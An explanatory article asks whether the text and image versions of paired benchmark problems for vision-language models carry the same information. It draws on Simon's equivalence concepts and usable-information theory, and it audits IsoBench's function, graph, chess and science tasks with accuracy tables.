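# Do text and image versions of a benchmark problem carry the same information?

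## What is compared when a model gets the same problem as text and as an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user can ask the same question about a chess position by typing out the position or uploading a picture of the board. Researchers test VLMs by giving them text and image versions of the same set of problems and comparing how often they answer each version correctly. Scores are usually higher on the text version, and many researchers interpret this gap as a weakness in how the model perceives pictures or reasons about them.

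If the text and image versions of a problem contain different information, or present the same information in forms that take different amounts of work to use, then part of the difference in scores comes from the problems and would appear with any solver.

### How text and images reach the language model

Text reaches the language model in fewer steps than an image does. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of characters. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, and the language model processes the sequence of embeddings. This process keeps every character, although the tokenizer may split the text in places where a human reader would not.

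An image goes through several steps before it reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. A vision encoder, a separate neural network with about 417 million parameters, turns the patches into vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 × 16, leaving 256 "visual tokens" that each represent a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Finally, a projection converts each visual token to the width of the language model's own vectors, and the tokens go into the prompt beside the text.

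Other models vary this design. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a small network merges and projects the encoder's output, and the resulting vectors sit in the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The successor to Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token. It also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). MOSS-VL differs more from the usual design. Its text sequence never contains visual tokens, and the language model accesses them only through dedicated cross-attention layers, one layer in every four (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026).

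How much detail a model receives from an image also depends on resizing. The first Qwen-VL shrank or stretched every image to 448 × 448 pixels. Since Qwen2-VL, the number of visual tokens has varied with the size of the image, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen3-VL makes 784 tokens from an image of 896 × 896 pixels, about three times as many as Gemma 3 makes from the same image. Commercial services resize images too. Anthropic counts one visual token per 28 × 28 pixels and scales down any image above a model's limit. In its worked example, a page of 1075 × 1520 pixels shrinks to 924 × 1307. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 6000 × 6000 pixels comes to 35,344 patches at original detail, which exceeds the limit, and to 2,500 after resizing. If a researcher uploads a finely drawn diagram, the model may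 therefore receive a less detailed version.

So the text and image versions of a problem enter the model by different routes. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) calls the image's passage through the encoder and projector "a noisy process", and this noise is a large part of what text–image comparisons are meant to detect.

### Paired benchmarks and the text–image gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. In a paired benchmark, every problem has at least one text version and one image version. *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an influential example. Each item consists of an instruction and several interchangeable representations of one instance. For example, the instruction might ask whether a function is even, odd or neither, and the model receives the function as either a formula or a plot.

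Researchers create the text and image versions of a problem in different ways. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) use *rendered text*, an image of the problem's text printed in black on a white background, so both versions contain the same characters. Tang and colleagues avoid rendering because, they argue, it mainly tests character recognition. They instead pair two established notations for the same object, such as a chess diagram and a line of chess code. For the science questions in IsoBench, one of the researchers wrote a description of each figure by hand.

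The text–image gap is a model's accuracy on the text versions of the problems minus its accuracy on the image versions, in percentage points. If a model answers 160 of 200 problems correctly from text (80%) and 124 from images (62%), the gap is 18 points. The best-known published gap is the 28.7 points that Fu and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Opus, an early 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

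A gap is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show which problems the model solves in each version. The 18-point gap could arise because the model solves 118 problems in both versions, 42 only as text, 6 only as images and 34 in neither. It could also arise if those numbers were 100, 60, 24 and 16. The 24 problems solved only as images in the second case are hard to reconcile with the idea that the image is simply a worse copy of the text. Lau and colleagues sort problems into these four groups and train their models on the ones solved only as text. Tang and colleagues report a related quantity, cross-modal agreement, which is the share of problems on which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, to both versions.

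A small gap between text and image accuracy does not show that a model has good vision. *TwinICL* (2026) warns that the gap can be small even when accuracy is poor on both versions. For example, a model that guesses on every problem has a gap of about zero.

Finally, the same problem can be written as text in more than one way. IsoBench supplies its functions both as formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, and as computer code. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, uses only the LaTeX form because a gap between code and image could just as well reflect an advantage of code over prose. Changing the text encoding can change the measured text–image gap even when the images and the model stay the same.

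### Another meaning of "modality gap"

Many papers, including *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *TokenSwap* (2026), call the text–image gap the "modality gap". Liang, Zhang and colleagues had already given that name to a geometric property of models such as CLIP in *Mind the Gap* (2022). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it learns to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared vector space. Liang and colleagues found that pictures and captions still occupy separate regions of that space. They traced the separation to how the two encoders are initialized and to the training objective, which then preserves it.

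The gap in this older sense is a distance. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures it between two averages, which in simple notation comes to

$$d = \lVert u - v \rVert$$

where *u* is the average of the vectors that the image encoder gives for a set of images, *v* is the average of the vectors that the text encoder gives for an equal number of texts, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. No question and no correct answer comes into it.

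The distance between text and image embeddings also has practical effects. Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025) show in *Fill the Gap* that a search through a mixed collection tends to return texts for a text query and images for an image query, whatever the content. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* that some separation is useful because certain features belong only to pictures or only to language. But the distance is not a measure of accuracy. In *Bigger Text Encoders*, it mostly shrinks as the encoders grow, while accuracy at sorting images into categories the model was not specifically trained on changes in a different pattern. A narrower modality gap in the embedding sense does not show whether a VLM solves a problem equally well from its text and its picture.

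### The notations

Most paired benchmarks draw on fields where a standard way of writing an object and a standard way of drawing it already exist.

**Graphs.** A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. An *edge list* names the joined pairs. For a graph with four nodes it might read A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D. An *adjacency matrix* gives each node a row and a column and has a 1 wherever an edge joins the two:

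```
    A  B  C  D
A   0  1  1  0
B   1  0  1  0
C   1  1  0  1
D   0  0  1  0
```

In problems about the greatest flow from one node to another, each edge has a direction and a capacity, and the matrix entries are the capacities. One matrix in IsoBench begins with the row 0 7 4 3 2, which means the first node can send 7 units to the second, 4 to the third, and so on. The image version is a drawing of circles connected by lines.

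**Chess.** Portable Game Notation (PGN) records the moves of a game from the start: `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`. To know where the pieces stand, the reader has to play the moves through. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) records the position itself. After those four moves it is

```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3
```

The slashes separate the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits give the number of empty squares. The remaining fields show whose turn it is, the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture, and two move counters. The image version is a picture of the board.

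**Molecules.** SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) represents a molecule as a line of atom symbols. Ethanol is `CCO`, two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. Acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, where the brackets enclose a side branch and the equals sign marks a double bond. The image version is the structural diagram used in chemistry textbooks.

**Music.** ABC notation writes a tune in letters beneath a short header:

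```
M:4/4
L:1/4
K:C
C D E F | G A B c |
```

The header sets the metre, the length of a plain letter (here a quarter note) and the key. The notes run up the scale from middle C to the C above, and the vertical strokes are bar lines. The image version is ordinary sheet music.

### What people conclude from a gap

Lau and colleagues describe weak vision as the field's dominant explanation for why models do worse on images than on text. This explanation assumes that a model which extracted the right content from an image would reason about it as well as it does about text. A gap in scores supports it only if everything the text states is present in the image and legible after resizing, and reading it is the only extra step. The function problems show how easily the last condition fails. Someone with the formula replaces *x* by −*x* and simplifies, while someone with the plot judges by eye whether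 the curve is symmetrical. A model may be good at one method and bad at the other with no fault in its vision.

Others conclude that the model perceives the image well enough but then reasons badly. Lau and colleagues say the model fails to apply the reasoning ability it shows on text to what it has read. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that models given an image tend to skip the step-by-step working they would write out for text. This conclusion needs independent evidence that the model read the image correctly, and two versions of the problem that require the same reasoning. Rendered text nearly meets the second requirement because the words are identical, but a drawing of a molecule and its SMILES string may not. The kind of image also matters, because recognising a dog in a picture is a different problem from reading the word "dog" in one. *TokenSwap* replaces words in a text with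 pictures of the things they name, and attributes most of the resulting loss in performance to difficulty recognising those things.

A third conclusion is that the model combines its two inputs poorly. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) gives models the text, the image, or both, finds that having both adds little or nothing over the text alone, and counts this as a sign of a bottleneck in fusing the two. This assumes that a model that combines its inputs well should gain from the second version, which is doubtful whenever the text is already complete. A perfect solver that has the full list of a graph's edges gains nothing from a drawing of the same graph, so a model that combines its inputs well would also score the same with both as with text alone. A score below the text-only score would be better evidence of poor integration.

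Fu and colleagues attribute the gap between text and image performance to the vision encoder, the way models combine the two inputs, and the language model, which may do better on text formats that were common in its training data. If this last explanation is right, some of the gap comes from the text format being familiar and has little to do with images.

### An edge list and a drawing

All of these conclusions assume that the model starts from the same place in both versions. In the four-node graph, for example, the question might be whether one can travel from A to D. A reader with the edge list only has to find A–C and then C–D. A reader with the drawing first has to find the circles, read their labels, follow each line from one end to the other, and recognize that lines that cross do not meet. The reader then has an edge list and can start on the problem that the text version poses.

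A graph problem can be given as a drawing or as a list of edges. Both versions contain everything needed for the answer, and one can be converted into the other as far as nodes and edges go, which is roughly what researchers mean when they call such a pair equivalent. But the drawing takes more work, because the model has to trace the lines to find the edges that the text already lists. The difference is slight with four nodes, but in a crowded drawing with thirty edges, tracing the lines may be most of the task.

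Suppose the invented model with the 18-point gap had been solving problems of this kind. The gap would show only that the model does worse when it must trace the lines before searching for a route. A fairer text version might give the coordinates of every circle and of both ends of every line, and leave the model to work out which circles each line joins. The gap against that text could be 18 points, or 5, or negative, and we couldn't tell which from the original two scores.

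## What does it mean for two versions to carry the same information?

Whether an edge list and a drawing of the same graph are equivalent depends on what equivalence requires. The most useful distinction here comes from Herbert Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). Simon proposed comparing representations with one another instead of describing them directly, because any language for describing them is itself a representation.

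### Two definitions of equivalence

Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a system can construct each from the other without losing anything. The sentence "distance equals average velocity times time" and the corresponding formula are equivalent in this sense.

Simon's example of a failure is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two square faces can appear to be in front. Suppose a system stores the drawing as a three-dimensional cube with one face labelled "front". The system can reconstruct the drawing from the stored cube, but the drawing does not determine which face had the label, so the stored version contains more information. A paired benchmark can have the same fault if the person writing the text works from the data that produced the picture. A description that names the front face contains information the drawing lacks, and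 better vision would not help a model recover it.

Two representations are *computationally equivalent* if a system can draw the same inferences from each with about the same amount of computation. Simon also allowed a looser version in which the amounts may differ by a constant factor. His example was two IBM computers with nearly the same design, one of which ran every operation faster.

A second example shows how much the two definitions differ. In rectangle ABCD, AB is twice as long as BC, E is the midpoint of AB, and F is the midpoint of CD. Do the lines EF and AC meet inside the rectangle?

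```
A-------E-------B
|  \    |       |
|    \  |       |
|       G       |
|       |  \    |
|       |    \  |
D-------F-------C
```

A solver could represent the problem as a set of propositions, together with the axioms of plane geometry, and prove that the lines must meet. It could also use the coordinates of the six points. With D at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1), the line EF is *x* = 1 and the line AC is *y* = 1 − *x*/2, so they meet at (1, ½). Or it could draw the figure and see that the lines cross at G. Simon considered all three informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent. He judged that people usually find the propositions hardest to use and the drawing easiest.

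The claim of informational equivalence assumes that the drawing is exact. On paper, AB is twice BC only to within the thickness of a line, while the coordinates give the ratio exactly. Precision also mattered in one of Simon's own informal experiments, in which people imagined the figure from a verbal description. He added a line from B to F, crossing AC at H, and marked its midpoint, J. Most people could tell that JH is shorter than HF, but fewer than half could tell that HF is exactly twice as long as JH. Those figures were imagined, but a printed plot can also make an ordering obvious and a ratio hard to read.

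### What a diagram makes quick

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) turned the second definition into something one can count. They called a representation *sentential* if its elements form a single sequence, and *diagrammatic* if it indexes them by their location in a plane. They then worked through how a problem-solving program would use each kind. The program has to search for relevant elements, recognise that they satisfy the conditions of a rule, and apply the rule to infer something new.

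One of Larkin and Simon's problems describes three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, and asks for the ratio of the weights when the system balances. The sentential and diagrammatic versions use the same rules of elementary physics, such as that a rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley. Both need the same seven inferences to find that the second weight is five times the first. In the sentential version, the program has to search a list for the elements that each rule needs. Some rules also require that a weight hangs from no other rope, so the program has to check the whole list. Larkin and Simon counted 138 elements searched over the seven steps. In the diagrammatic version, the program hardly has to search, because it moves from one location to the next and never has more than two neighbouring locations to consider.

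Their geometry problem shows a different way a diagram saves work. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and also cross each other between the parallels, where one cuts the other's segment in half. The task is to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent. The text doesn't name the triangles or most of their sides and angles, so the program had to construct these parts before it could use any theorem. It started with 15 elements, added 78 with "perceptual" rules that produced what a person would see at a glance, and needed 10 more from the rules of geometry to finish the proof. Most of what the program added was therefore information the diagram already shows.

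Larkin and Simon concluded that a diagram is so helpful because the human eye supplies the 78 elements "at essentially zero cost". They assumed this rather than measuring it. The assumption is reasonable for an educated adult looking at a few lines, but it is in dispute for a VLM. If finding the triangles is hard for a model, the diagram may lose its advantage over the text or even become the harder version. The easier version can therefore differ between readers.

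### Equivalence for which use?

Waszek's *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (2023) traces these definitions to a dispute among psychologists in the 1970s over whether the mind contains anything like images. In the best-known experiment, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Their response time grew in proportion to the angle between the two views, as if they were turning the object in their heads. Simon hoped to settle the dispute with such timings. If a form of representation is just the set of operations it makes fast, researchers can identify the form by measuring which tasks people do quickly.

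Waszek illustrates the idea with a university that keeps its student files in a basement. If the archivists shelve the files by student number, they can find a file by number at once, but may have to search every shelf to find one by name. If they shelve by name, the reverse is true. The two systems are informationally equivalent because the archivists can always convert one into the other. They could also leave the files in numerical order and keep an alphabetical index beside them. The offices upstairs only send down requests, so they would not notice the difference.

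The index also shows the problem with defining a representation by its fast operations. Waszek argues that, on this definition, one geometrical diagram counts as two representations when a novice and an expert use it, because the expert sees pairs of equal angles that the novice has to work out, while a diagram and a table count as one representation if people use them in the same way. Larkin and Simon gave their program lists with location labels rather than a picture, so in Waszek's view they modelled one use of the pulley diagram and not the diagram itself. He also draws on the philosopher David Kirsh to argue that, in an ordinary computer, how explicit information is, in the sense of being "there on the page", depends only on how quickly a program can get at it.

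This is a strong objection to the claim that text is generally more explicit than images. It is weaker against a paired benchmark, which already has a fixed task, but researchers must also specify who is reading and by what method.

### Reading off and inferring

Logicians have tried to define what is explicit using the notation alone, without mentioning speed. In *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information*, Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima begin with the parts of a representation that assert something true or false. On a metro map, a line between two stations asserts that they are directly connected, while a station's name asserts nothing by itself. One statement is *observable* from another if it repeats some of these assertions and adds nothing stronger. If a reader has to combine assertions to reach a conclusion, the conclusion is inferred, not observed.

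Suppose that sets P and Q have no members in common and that everything in R is also in P. Two formulas can state this:

$$P \cap Q = \varnothing, \qquad R \subseteq P$$

Suppose one formula states that sets P and Q have no members in common, and another states that R is a subset of P. It follows that R and Q have no members in common, but neither formula states this, so a reader has to infer it. An Euler diagram represents each set as a closed curve. Drawing P and Q apart and R inside P necessarily places R outside Q, so the reader can observe the third fact in the diagram. Stapleton and colleagues call this an *observational advantage* of the diagram, meaning a statement that can be observed from one of two representations with the same overall content but not from the other.

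Sentences can have the advantage too. Stapleton and colleagues give two Euler diagrams that together have the same content as the formulas *P* = *Q* and *P* ∩ *R* = ∅. The second formula states that *P* and *R* are disjoint, but neither diagram shows this, so a reader has to combine the diagrams to infer it. So the advantage depends on how the content is divided up in each version, as well as on whether the version is a picture.

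The theory accounts very well for a text that includes an intermediate conclusion, but it misses the difficulty of tracing lines. A connection between two nodes is observable from a metro map, so by the same reasoning it is observable from a drawing of a graph, however many other lines cross it. The edge list then has no observational advantage over the drawing for single connections. Stapleton and colleagues treat visual clutter as a separate influence on how easily people extract information. Comparing text and image scores requires a measure of effort, which their definition does not include.

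### Why entropy misses hidden preprocessing

Information theory offers a numerical test for whether a version contains enough to answer the question. Pick a problem at random from a benchmark, and let *Y* be its correct answer, *T* its text version and *X* its image version, with the question included in both. The *entropy* of *Y* measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the problem:

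$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

For a yes/no question where both answers are equally common, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*T*) is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who has seen the text. Both versions are sufficient for the task when nothing remains:

$$H(Y \mid T) = H(Y \mid X) = 0$$

This condition rules out some unfair pairs. Suppose resizing blurs one image in ten so badly that "yes" and "no" remain equally likely. Then *H*(*Y*|*X*) is 0.1 bits, and no solver can average more than 95% on the images, since it can only guess on the blurred ones. Even a perfect solver would score 5 points lower on the images than on the text.

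The condition does not reveal hidden preprocessing. Suppose a text lists the edges of a graph and asks whether one can travel from A to D, and a second version adds the answer, "yes", at the end. An ideal reader has no uncertainty left after reading the second version, so it is sufficient, as the word "yes" alone would be. The original edge list and the drawing are also sufficient, so all three versions get the same score even though one of them states the answer.

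A general theorem lies behind this. The *mutual information* between the image and the answer is the reduction in uncertainty that the image brings, *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*). The *data processing inequality* states that no computation on *X* can increase it:

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here *t* is any function. If *X* is the drawing and *t* is a procedure that traces every line and returns a list of edges, the list cannot contain more information about the answer than the drawing does. When both are sufficient, the two quantities are equal, so the value of the tracing is zero. The theorem is correct, but it describes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom tracing lines and searching for a route take no effort.

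### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with a limited one. They begin with a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader may use. Each method takes an input and returns a probability for every possible answer. The set must also let the reader ignore the input and give the same prediction regardless, so that receiving an input never restricts what the reader can predict. The uncertainty that remains is then the lowest average penalty that any method in *V* can achieve, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer:

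$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value that the methods reach or approach, and 𝔼 for the average over problems. Usable information is the improvement over having no input at all, written ∅:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible method. With a smaller *V*, processing the data can increase it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a message encrypted using RSA, a standard scheme with a public encryption key. Someone with unlimited computation could work out either the plain text or the encrypted text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with any fact about the message. But a program that can only do ordinary language processing gets almost no information from the encrypted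 text and a great deal from the plain text, so decrypting the message increases the usable information.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about words. The inequality still holds, but it is a theorem about mutual information and does not cover usable information, which is a different quantity.

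The comparison of an edge list with a drawing seems to have lacked the concept of usable information. Suppose *V* contains programs that can look up a stated connection and follow it to the next, but cannot trace a line. For these programs, the edge list has the full 1 bit of usable information about a balanced yes/no question and the drawing has none. One could therefore call two versions equivalent when they have the same amount of usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the framework's main strength as putting many kinds of comparison on one scale, in bits.

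The proposal depends on the choice of *V*, and the obvious choice is the model under test. The uncertainty without any input is then the same for both versions, so it cancels:

$$I_V(T \to Y) - I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid X) - H_V(Y \mid T)$$

Suppose the best available method gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every text version and 0.6 on every image version of a balanced yes/no question. The remaining uncertainty is 0.15 bits for the texts and 0.74 bits for the images, a difference of about 0.58 bits. If the method samples its answers from these probabilities, it will be right on about 90% of the texts and 60% of the images, a text–image gap of 30 points. The 0.58 bits and the 30 points measure the same performance under two scoring rules.

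The two measures are not identical. A single fixed model is too narrow to serve as *V*, but according to *Data Checklist*, models fine-tuned (trained further on the task) with no frozen parameters meet the requirement. Usable information then describes the best such a model could do after training on these problems, while a benchmark usually scores the model without that training. This difference does not remove the circularity. If a pair counts as unequal whenever the tested model gets less from the image, then a model with poor vision makes every pair unequal, and no gap between its text and image scores could be evidence of poor vision. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), the amount of usable information depends on the expressiveness and built-in tendencies of the predictive model as well as on the representation.

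Explicitness therefore needs a measure that does not involve the model under test. One precedent is the count of elements searched in Larkin and Simon. For graphs, one could take a text that gives only coordinates and count the comparisons a simple program makes to match lines to circles. Checking both ends of *m* lines against *n* circles takes 2*mn* comparisons, which is 32 for a graph with four nodes and four edges and 720 for one with twelve nodes and thirty edges. The edge list requires none, because its author has already done the matching. A more efficient program would need fewer comparisons, so the count depends on the method, as Waszek's argument implies. But it does not depend on which VLM is tested, so a gap can still count as evidence about the VLM.

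*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a more general measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. The measure is meant to guide the selection of training data. Anyone who applied it to paired benchmarks would still have to choose the limit on computation, though they could do so before testing any model.

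### The weakness of a one-to-one mapping

Researchers often define "isomorphic" versions as ones with a bijection between them, and IsoBench relies on a notion of this kind. A bijection pairs every text with exactly one image and every image with exactly one text. The existence of such a pairing guarantees very little about whether a text and its image carry the same information.

A benchmark of 200 problems could use the bare numbers 1 to 200 as its text versions. The numbers and images match one to one, so if a bijection is enough, "37" counts as isomorphic to the drawing of problem 37. The numbers also satisfy the entropy condition, since each number in this set has exactly one correct answer. But no reader could solve a problem from its number without the key. To exclude this case, researchers have to fix the conversion in advance and require it to work on new problems. They also have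 to require it to preserve structure, which is what mathematicians mean by an isomorphism. For graphs, that means two nodes are joined by an edge in one version exactly when they are in the other.

Requiring a conversion to preserve structure leaves two problems. A text with the answer attached still qualifies, because the edges already determine the answer and deleting it restores the original text. One version can also be harder to read than the other. Larkin and Simon point out that Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same spoken language, but Serbian uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Croatian the Roman one. The two alphabets match almost letter for letter, yet people who read one fluently still struggle with the same words in the other. A language model that has seen far more of one notation than another may have a similar difficulty, even though both are text.

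There is usually no bijection between edge lists and drawings, because the same edge list can be drawn with its nodes in many different places. A one-to-one match exists only if the researcher fixes a single layout for each graph or decides that layout does not count. Ignoring layout is reasonable only if the question does not depend on it.

### Three grades of equivalence

**Full recoverability** means that a procedure fixed in advance can rebuild each version completely from the other, which is Simon's informational equivalence. In terms of entropy, *H*(*T*|*X*) and *H*(*X*|*T*) are both zero. An edge list and a drawing fall short of this grade because the list does not record where the circles are. A text that gave the colour of every pixel would meet it but would be almost useless to a language model. Full recoverability is therefore a poor guide to fairness, even though it is the strictest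 of the three grades about content.

A pair of versions has **sufficiency for the task** when each version determines the correct answer, so *H*(*Y*|*T*) and *H*(*Y*|*X*) are both zero. A pair can have this grade for one question but not for another. The edge list and the drawing both determine whether one can travel from A to D. But the edge list does not determine whether any two lines in the drawing cross, because the same four-node graph can be drawn with or without a crossing. If a pair lacks sufficiency, even a perfect solver will show a gap between the two versions.

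**Equal computation for a stated reader** means that a particular reader, using a particular method, does about the same amount of work to get the answer from either version. This adapts Simon's computational equivalence to a single task, and it is the grade that hidden preprocessing breaks. Stockdill (2022), in *Automating representation change across domains for reasoning*, builds a similar separation into software that recommends representations to people. One part estimates whether a notation can express what the problem needs, and another estimates how much effort the notation takes for a user whose abilities the system has profiled. His running example is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which can be written in algebra as *n*(*n* + 1)/2 or drawn as a triangle of dots that fills half of an *n* by (*n* + 1) rectangle. Both express the result, and which one takes less effort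 depends on the user.

Anyone who specifies a reader for the comparison also has to specify which operations that reader can do in a single step. Simon defined a representation as a way of organising data together with the operations that are fast on it. If following a line from one circle to another is a single step, as Larkin and Simon assumed for the human eye, then the drawing and the edge list are roughly equal, and a model that does worse on the drawing is failing at something the specified reader finds easy. If following a line takes many steps, the text version removes part of the problem. Researchers who make this choice differently can disagree about whether the pair was fair even when they agree on everything a model did.

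## What does a text version state outright that the image leaves to be worked out?

We can judge whether a pair is fair only if we know which steps the text's writer has already done for the reader. There are seven common kinds of this hidden preprocessing.

| Kind | What the text gives | What a reader of the image has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the parts | A separate formula for each straight piece of a function | Find where one piece ends and the next begins |
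| Listing the relations | A matrix of the edges in a graph | Trace every line from one circle to another |
| Giving exact values | A coefficient of −3 | Judge heights on a curve by eye |
| Binding labels to parts | "The branch with switch X has a 5-ohm resistor" | Decide which printed number belongs to which component |
| Choosing what is relevant | Only the distance between two magnets | Consider the magnets' sizes as well, and rule them out |
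| Settling ambiguities | A field showing that it is White's turn | Guess whose turn it is |
| Adding history or conclusions | Every move of a chess game | Work out the result from the final position |

A text version that lists or labels an image's parts and relations usually saves the reader work without adding information, because a patient reader could make the same lists from a clear drawing. Exact values add information when the drawing is too coarse to show a difference that matters. Including only what is relevant removes information, which can make a problem easier because the reader has less to consider. Settling an ambiguity or adding history gives the reader facts that the image may not contain, so even a perfect solver could score higher on the text.

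The simplest way for a text version to list the parts of an image is to name an object in it. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), rewriting questions to name the subject shown in the image raised nearly every model's score by roughly 10 to 20 points.

IsoBench has examples of all seven kinds. The models it tested date from early 2024 and their scores are outdated, but researchers still use its problems. Fu and colleagues also published enough prompts and per-task scores for anyone to audit the pairs of text and image versions.

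### How Fu and colleagues built the pairs

IsoBench has 1,887 problems in ten tasks. For the 896 mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues generated functions at random, wrote each one in LaTeX and as code for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and plotted it. They checked by hand that the property in question was visible in each plot. The 384 graph problems come with a drawing, an adjacency matrix and a "story", which might present the nodes as cities and ask whether you can drive from one to another. The 457 chess problems come from the website Lichess. Each has a picture of the board and three text versions: PGN, FEN, and a plain list of which piece stands on which square. The 150 science questions, most of them from an older test called ScienceQA, come with a figure and a written description of it.

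The table gives the accuracy of two of the models, in percent, along with the score that guessing would earn.

| Task (problems) | GPT-4 Turbo, image | GPT-4 Turbo, text | Claude 3 Opus, image | Claude 3 Opus, text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd function (384) | 56.3 | LaTeX 77.1, code 67.7 | 43.2 | LaTeX 73.7, code 77.6 | 33.3 |
| Convex or concave (256) | 74.8 | LaTeX 65.6, code 66.0 | 49.6 | LaTeX 91.4, code 93.0 | 50.0 |
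| Counting breakpoints (256) | 5.9 | LaTeX 86.7, code 96.1 | 31.7 | LaTeX 98.4, code 90.2 | 50.0 |
| Graph connectivity (128) | 75.8 | matrix 80.5, story 95.1 | 53.1 | matrix 82.0, story 94.5 | 50.0 |
| Maximum flow (128) | 36.7 | matrix 32.8, story 56.3 | 12.5 | matrix 56.3, story 73.4 | about 4 |
| Graph isomorphism (128) | 50.0 | matrix 62.5, story 57.0 | 51.6 | matrix 50.0, story 53.1 | 50.0 |
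| Winner of a chess game (257) | 54.3 | PGN 85.7, FEN 50.4, list 50.4 | 41.5 | PGN 66.3, FEN 74.4, list 60.1 | 33.3 |
| Chess puzzles (200) | 1.0 | PGN 0.0, FEN 4.5, list 1.0 | 0.5 | PGN 0.5, FEN 2.0, list 1.0 | about 3 |
| Physics (75) | 74.7 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 89.3 | 38.3 |
| Chemistry (75) | 69.3 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 90.7 | 38.3 |

Some of the differences in this table may come from the models tested rather than from what the versions contain. Fu and colleagues list two releases of GPT-4 (`gpt-4-0125-preview` and `gpt-4-vision-preview`) and two of Gemini (`gemini-1.0-pro` and `gemini-pro-vision`). The names suggest that one release of each answered the text versions and the other answered the image versions. If so, the gaps for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini are each between two different models. They list only one release of Claude 3 Opus, so its gap is the least likely of the three to have this problem.

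The way researchers make the images also affects the gap in accuracy between text and image versions. In *TokenSwap*, models were on average 4.6% more accurate with generated pictures than with pictures found by a search, which often contained distracting details. Fu and colleagues drew their graphs in random styles, so some may be harder to read than others.

### Functions: counting pieces and checking exponents

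A breakpoint is a place where a function made of straight pieces changes its slope. One of the problems that Fu and colleagues print gives this formula and asks how many breakpoints the function has, not counting the two ends:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 28.88x + 375.32 & -14.9 < x \le -9.53 \\ -18.18x - 73.3 & -9.53 < x \le 1.47 \\ 54.18x - 179.55 & 1.47 < x \le 5.16 \\ 277.33 - 34.43x & 5.16 < x \le 10.95 \end{cases}$$

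The formula gives each piece of the function its own line, so its four lines mean three breakpoints. As long as neighbouring pieces have different slopes, a reader can find the answer by counting the lines and subtracting one, without knowing anything about functions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older text-only model, scored 100% on this task from LaTeX but only 36.7% on the even-or-odd task, where guessing would score 33.3%. A model can therefore solve the breakpoint problems with almost no ability to analyse a formula.

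The plots themselves are fair. The line in the printed problem has three sharp corners, at heights of about 100, −100 and 100, and they are easy to see in the plot. Claude 3 reported only two, at *x* = 0 and at about *x* = 5, and said the line rises before 0, falls until 5 and then rises again. According to the formula, the line rises until −9.53, falls until 1.47, rises until 5.16 and then falls, so Claude 3 had the direction wrong over nearly three quarters of the plot's width. Having the formula makes the text version easier, but that can't explain this mistake. Fu and colleagues also found that models mishandled the two ends of the line, which the prompt told them to ignore.

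GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly from about 15 of the 256 plots, or 5.9%. People find this task trivial, so the score is good evidence that the model is weak with images. The 80.8-point gap between this score and the model's 86.7% on the text version adds nothing to that evidence, because the text score mostly shows that the model can count lines.

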